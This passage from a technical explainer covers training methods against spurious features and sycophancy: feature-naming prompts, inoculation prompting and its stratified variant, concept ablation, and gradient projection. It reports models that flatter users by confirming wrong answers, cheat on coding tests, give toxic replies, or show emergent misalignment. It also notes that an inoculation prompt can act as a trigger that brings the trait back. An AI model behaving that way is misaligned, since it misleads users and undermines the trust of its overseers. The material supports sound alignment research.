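Developers always know which feature they want a classifier to learn, so they can state it in the prompt. In the August 2026 experiments, the neutral prompt asked only whether a passage belonged to category X or Y. The explicit prompt defined the categories. For numerical density, it told the model to answer X if the text gave several concrete figures and Y if it gave essentially none, and to ignore everything else.

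Naming the intended feature moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it in the large majority of 1,326 conditions. This usually held even when the named feature had been losing, which is the case that matters in practice. However, the shift was not always large enough to make the named feature win, and classifiers moved away from some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when they were named. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for lying.

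Naming the intended feature in the instruction barely affected probes. The instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it, but the activations for the passage hardly changed. The instruction seems to affect how the model uses what it has read when it chooses an answer, a step that a probe on the passage skips. A developer who cannot clean up the training data may therefore do better with a fine-tuned classifier than with a probe, although the classifier costs more to run.

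Naming the intended feature in an instruction only makes that rule easier to learn than the other. The training data are still ambiguous, because both features predict every label. Naming takes little enough effort to use anyway, but only a test on examples where the two features predict different labels can show whether it worked.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also adds an instruction to the training prompts, but the instruction is to show the unwanted trait, and the developer removes it at deployment. Wichers and colleagues tried it on the arithmetic data from which Gemma 2B had learned to confirm wrong solutions. They added sentences such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts and left the replies unchanged.

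With an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct, the model can produce the replies it is trained to imitate by following the instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model confirms a solution 5% of the time by default and 90% of the time with the instruction. If the training reply confirms the solution, the model's error is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so the instruction makes the push towards agreeing with users in general more than nine times weaker.

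Most instructions of this kind reduced sycophancy on the arithmetic task and on others, usually with a small loss of task accuracy. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the sentence above made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong solutions, so the developer has to name the exact trait they want to reduce.

Wichers and colleagues also tested the method on a spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. Then they tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience have higher sentiment recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Naming an irrelevant concept instead, such as shoe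 size, worked much worse.

In two other settings, inoculation reduced cheating on coding problems and toxic replies to online posts. Across the settings, instructions that brought out the trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. One exception was a base model that did not yet follow instructions, where how strongly an instruction brought out the trait did not predict how well it worked.

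The method made two of the six models tested more willing to show the bad behaviour when a user asked for it. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. And the developer has to know about the unwanted trait in advance, so the method can't prevent the unexpected traits that cause much of the trouble in preference data.

### Whether inoculation only hides the trait

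Later experiments raised a more basic objection. If every training prompt contains the same added sentence, the model may learn to show what it was taught only when that sentence is present. Tests without the sentence would then show less of the unwanted trait even though the model still had it, and the useful lessons would also be harder to bring out.

To check this, researchers replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. At least some irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits in five of seven setups, while they had the opposite effect in one and the result was inconclusive in another. An irrelevant sentence does not explain the training replies, so any suppression must come from the difference between the training and test prompts.

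The researchers also reworded the inoculation prompts, in most setups thousands of times, so that the model couldn't make what it learned depend on one fixed sentence. In five setups, this restored at least part of the desired trait, but often brought back the unwanted one too. For example, when a model learned to write playful French, a fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both the playfulness and the French. With reworded instructions, most of the French came back and the playfulness increased only slightly. In the emergent misalignment setups, by contrast, rewording removed much of the prompts' benefit.

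An instruction may also describe the training replies so completely that the model has almost nothing left to learn. The unwanted trait then stays rare because training has had little effect overall. The researchers concluded that inoculation is real, but that these other causes account for part of its measured effect, a share that varies by setup.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, offer a version that deals with part of this objection. They argue that ordinary inoculation never shows the model what to do when the added sentence is absent. Their stratified version supplies that evidence in three steps:

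1. **Sort the data.** A classifier looks for examples that clearly lack the unwanted trait. Everything else, including doubtful cases, counts as contaminated.
2. **Assign the prompts.** Contaminated examples get the inoculation prompt. Clean ones get a mixture of neutral prompts, irrelevant statements, instructions to do the opposite and instructions to ignore the inoculation prompt.
3. **Repeat the clean examples.** They appear several times, until they fill a chosen share of the training data.

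The main experiments used 250 different clean examples about five times each, so they made up 1,250 of the 5,000 training examples. The other 3,750 contained both the desired and the unwanted trait. In one of the five settings, the desired trait was self-introductions and the unwanted trait was sycophancy. When prompts did not request the unwanted trait, the models showed it about as rarely, on average across the settings, as models trained only on clean data. The models also kept more of the desired trait than they did with ordinary inoculation.

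Clean examples worked better when their prompts varied. With a single neutral prompt, they restored the desired trait but only modestly reduced the unwanted one under other prompts. The stratified version also reduced emergent misalignment further in the two settings with harmful advice. Misalignment was close to its original level after training on dangerous advice about extreme sports, but the reduction was smaller for risky financial advice.

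Sorting a sycophantic example among the clean ones teaches the model that sycophancy is normal without the inoculation prompt, and the trait returns as such errors accumulate. The reverse error does little damage. Developers can therefore use a weak sycophancy classifier to sort the examples, provided it accepts as clean only those it classifies with high confidence. However, a classifier that has learned a partner feature may assign high confidence to wrong answers, so developers need to test it on conflict cells first.

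Anyone who uses the exact inoculation prompt can still elicit the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing the prompt with some clean replies, or by adding a rare password to it that a developer could block when the model is in use. These steps weaken or narrow the trigger but don't remove the trait. The experiments used artificial data with clean examples available by design. They covered only supervised fine-tuning, so later reinforcement learning might undo the effect.

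### Changing what the model can learn from

Another group of methods leaves the prompts and texts alone and interferes with learning itself. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which works as follows:

1. Find the direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept.
2. During fine-tuning, remove the part of the activations that lies along this direction.
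3. Train on the original data, so that the model has to fit them without using the concept.
4. Stop removing anything once training is over.

The invented example shows why this can work. Being in Spanish adds a = (4, 1) to the activations and lying adds b = (1, 2). Removing everything along a turns an activation h into

h − [(h · a)/|a|²] a.

Spanish then adds nothing. Since b · a = 6 and |a|² = 17, lying adds (1, 2) − (6/17)(4, 1), or about (−0.41, 1.65). This is a multiple of (−1, 4), the weights that classified all four cells correctly. A probe trained on Spanish lies and accurate English would now learn those weights, even without counterexamples.

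Removing one feature weakens the other more when the two overlap more. Here, removing the Spanish direction leaves the lying direction with about 58% of its squared length. Nothing would have remained if the two had pointed in exactly the same direction. Sycophantic and factual agreement share part of their direction in the model Buchan studied, so removing one could weaken the other.

Casademunt and colleagues reported that their method cut misaligned answers tenfold in models prone to emergent misalignment, without making them worse at the task in the training data. That is a strong result for a behaviour the model adopts, but it does not show that the method would make lying a stronger cue for a classifier. The method also depends on finding the right direction, and a developer who does not know that validation-seeking is the partner feature will not know to remove it.

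Gradient projection applies the same idea to the updates instead of the activations. Let g be the gradient that training would normally follow and v the gradient for an unwanted behaviour. The developer replaces g with

g − [(g · v)/|v|²] v,

which is at right angles to v, so a small step along it leaves the unwanted behaviour unchanged to a first approximation. For a linear probe that starts with zero weights, with a in place of v, this gives the same weights as removing a from the activations. In a deep network the guarantee covers only small steps, and v itself changes as training proceeds. The developer also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour from which to calculate v.

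A cruder approach is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the start of each reply, which usually determines whether the model refuses or complies. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, one such method kept Qwen2.5-3B's compliance with harmful requests within 2.3 percentage points of the original after training on requests for legal documents. But the model's win rate on harmless requests for such documents rose by only 11.5 points, compared with 29.7 for SafeStyle, so protecting the refusals made the style harder to learn.

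The best comparison of interventions for preference training is Goodfire's work on OLMo 2. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in suspicious pairs worked better than deleting the pairs, probably because deletion only stops those pairs from reinforcing the fault, whereas swapping also trains the model against it. This approach doesn't require a theory about which feature is responsible, but it does require a model that already shows the fault and a way to trace the fault to particular pairs.

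Removing suspicious pairs did little to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3, presumably because most of the data contributed slightly to it. In such cases, it would be better to change how the pairs are made, for example by not always pairing a large model's reply with a small one's.

### A sycophancy classifier, step by step

Suppose a developer has 1,000 sycophantic replies, all to users who seek validation, and 1,000 honest replies to users who state their claims neutrally. At least four rules fit these data, and they differ only in the conflict cells:

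| Rule | Honest reply, user seeks validation | Sycophantic reply, neutral user |
|---|---|---|
| Flag sycophancy | pass | flag |
| Flag users who seek validation | flag | pass |
| Flag only if both are present | pass | pass |
| Flag if either is present | flag | flag |

Honest replies to validation-seeking users are probably easier to obtain than sycophantic replies to neutral users, since a language model can write a corrected reply for each of the 1,000 existing conversations. If the developer adds only these honest replies, the classifier can still learn to flag a text only when both features are present, and it will miss sycophancy towards neutral users. If the developer adds only sycophantic replies to neutral users, the classifier can learn to flag a text when either feature is present, and it will wrongly flag honest replies to validation-seeking users. The developer needs to add both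 kinds of reply to rule out all three wrong rules.

The developer can fill the other cell by editing some of the sycophantic conversations, as for a conflict-cell test. But if only the counterexamples contain rewritten text, the classifier could learn to fit every label by flagging validation-seeking users and reversing its answer whenever a conversation looks rewritten. To prevent this, the developer can rewrite some of the ordinary examples in the same way without changing their features.

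The number of counterexamples matters more than their share, so it makes sense to start with about 50 per cell and keep doubling until accuracy on held-out conflict-cell texts stops improving. The developer should fine-tune a classifier and state in its prompt that only agreement with a mistaken claim counts as sycophancy, however the user asks. A probe would probably be unaffected by that instruction and depend entirely on the counterexamples.

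More partner features, such as opening apologies, may become apparent later. Sycophancy and three partner features already make 16 combinations, so varying the partner features at random in both sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples is easier than covering every combination by hand.

A developer who wants to make the model itself less sycophantic can reuse much of this material. The training data should include honest corrections for users who ask for reassurance and for users who don't, so that the model does not learn to correct mistakes only when asked for reassurance. In preference training, the developer can label two equally accurate corrections, one warm and one blunt, as a tie. The data should also include conversations in which each kind of user is right and the model agrees. Otherwise the model may learn to contradict people even when they are right.
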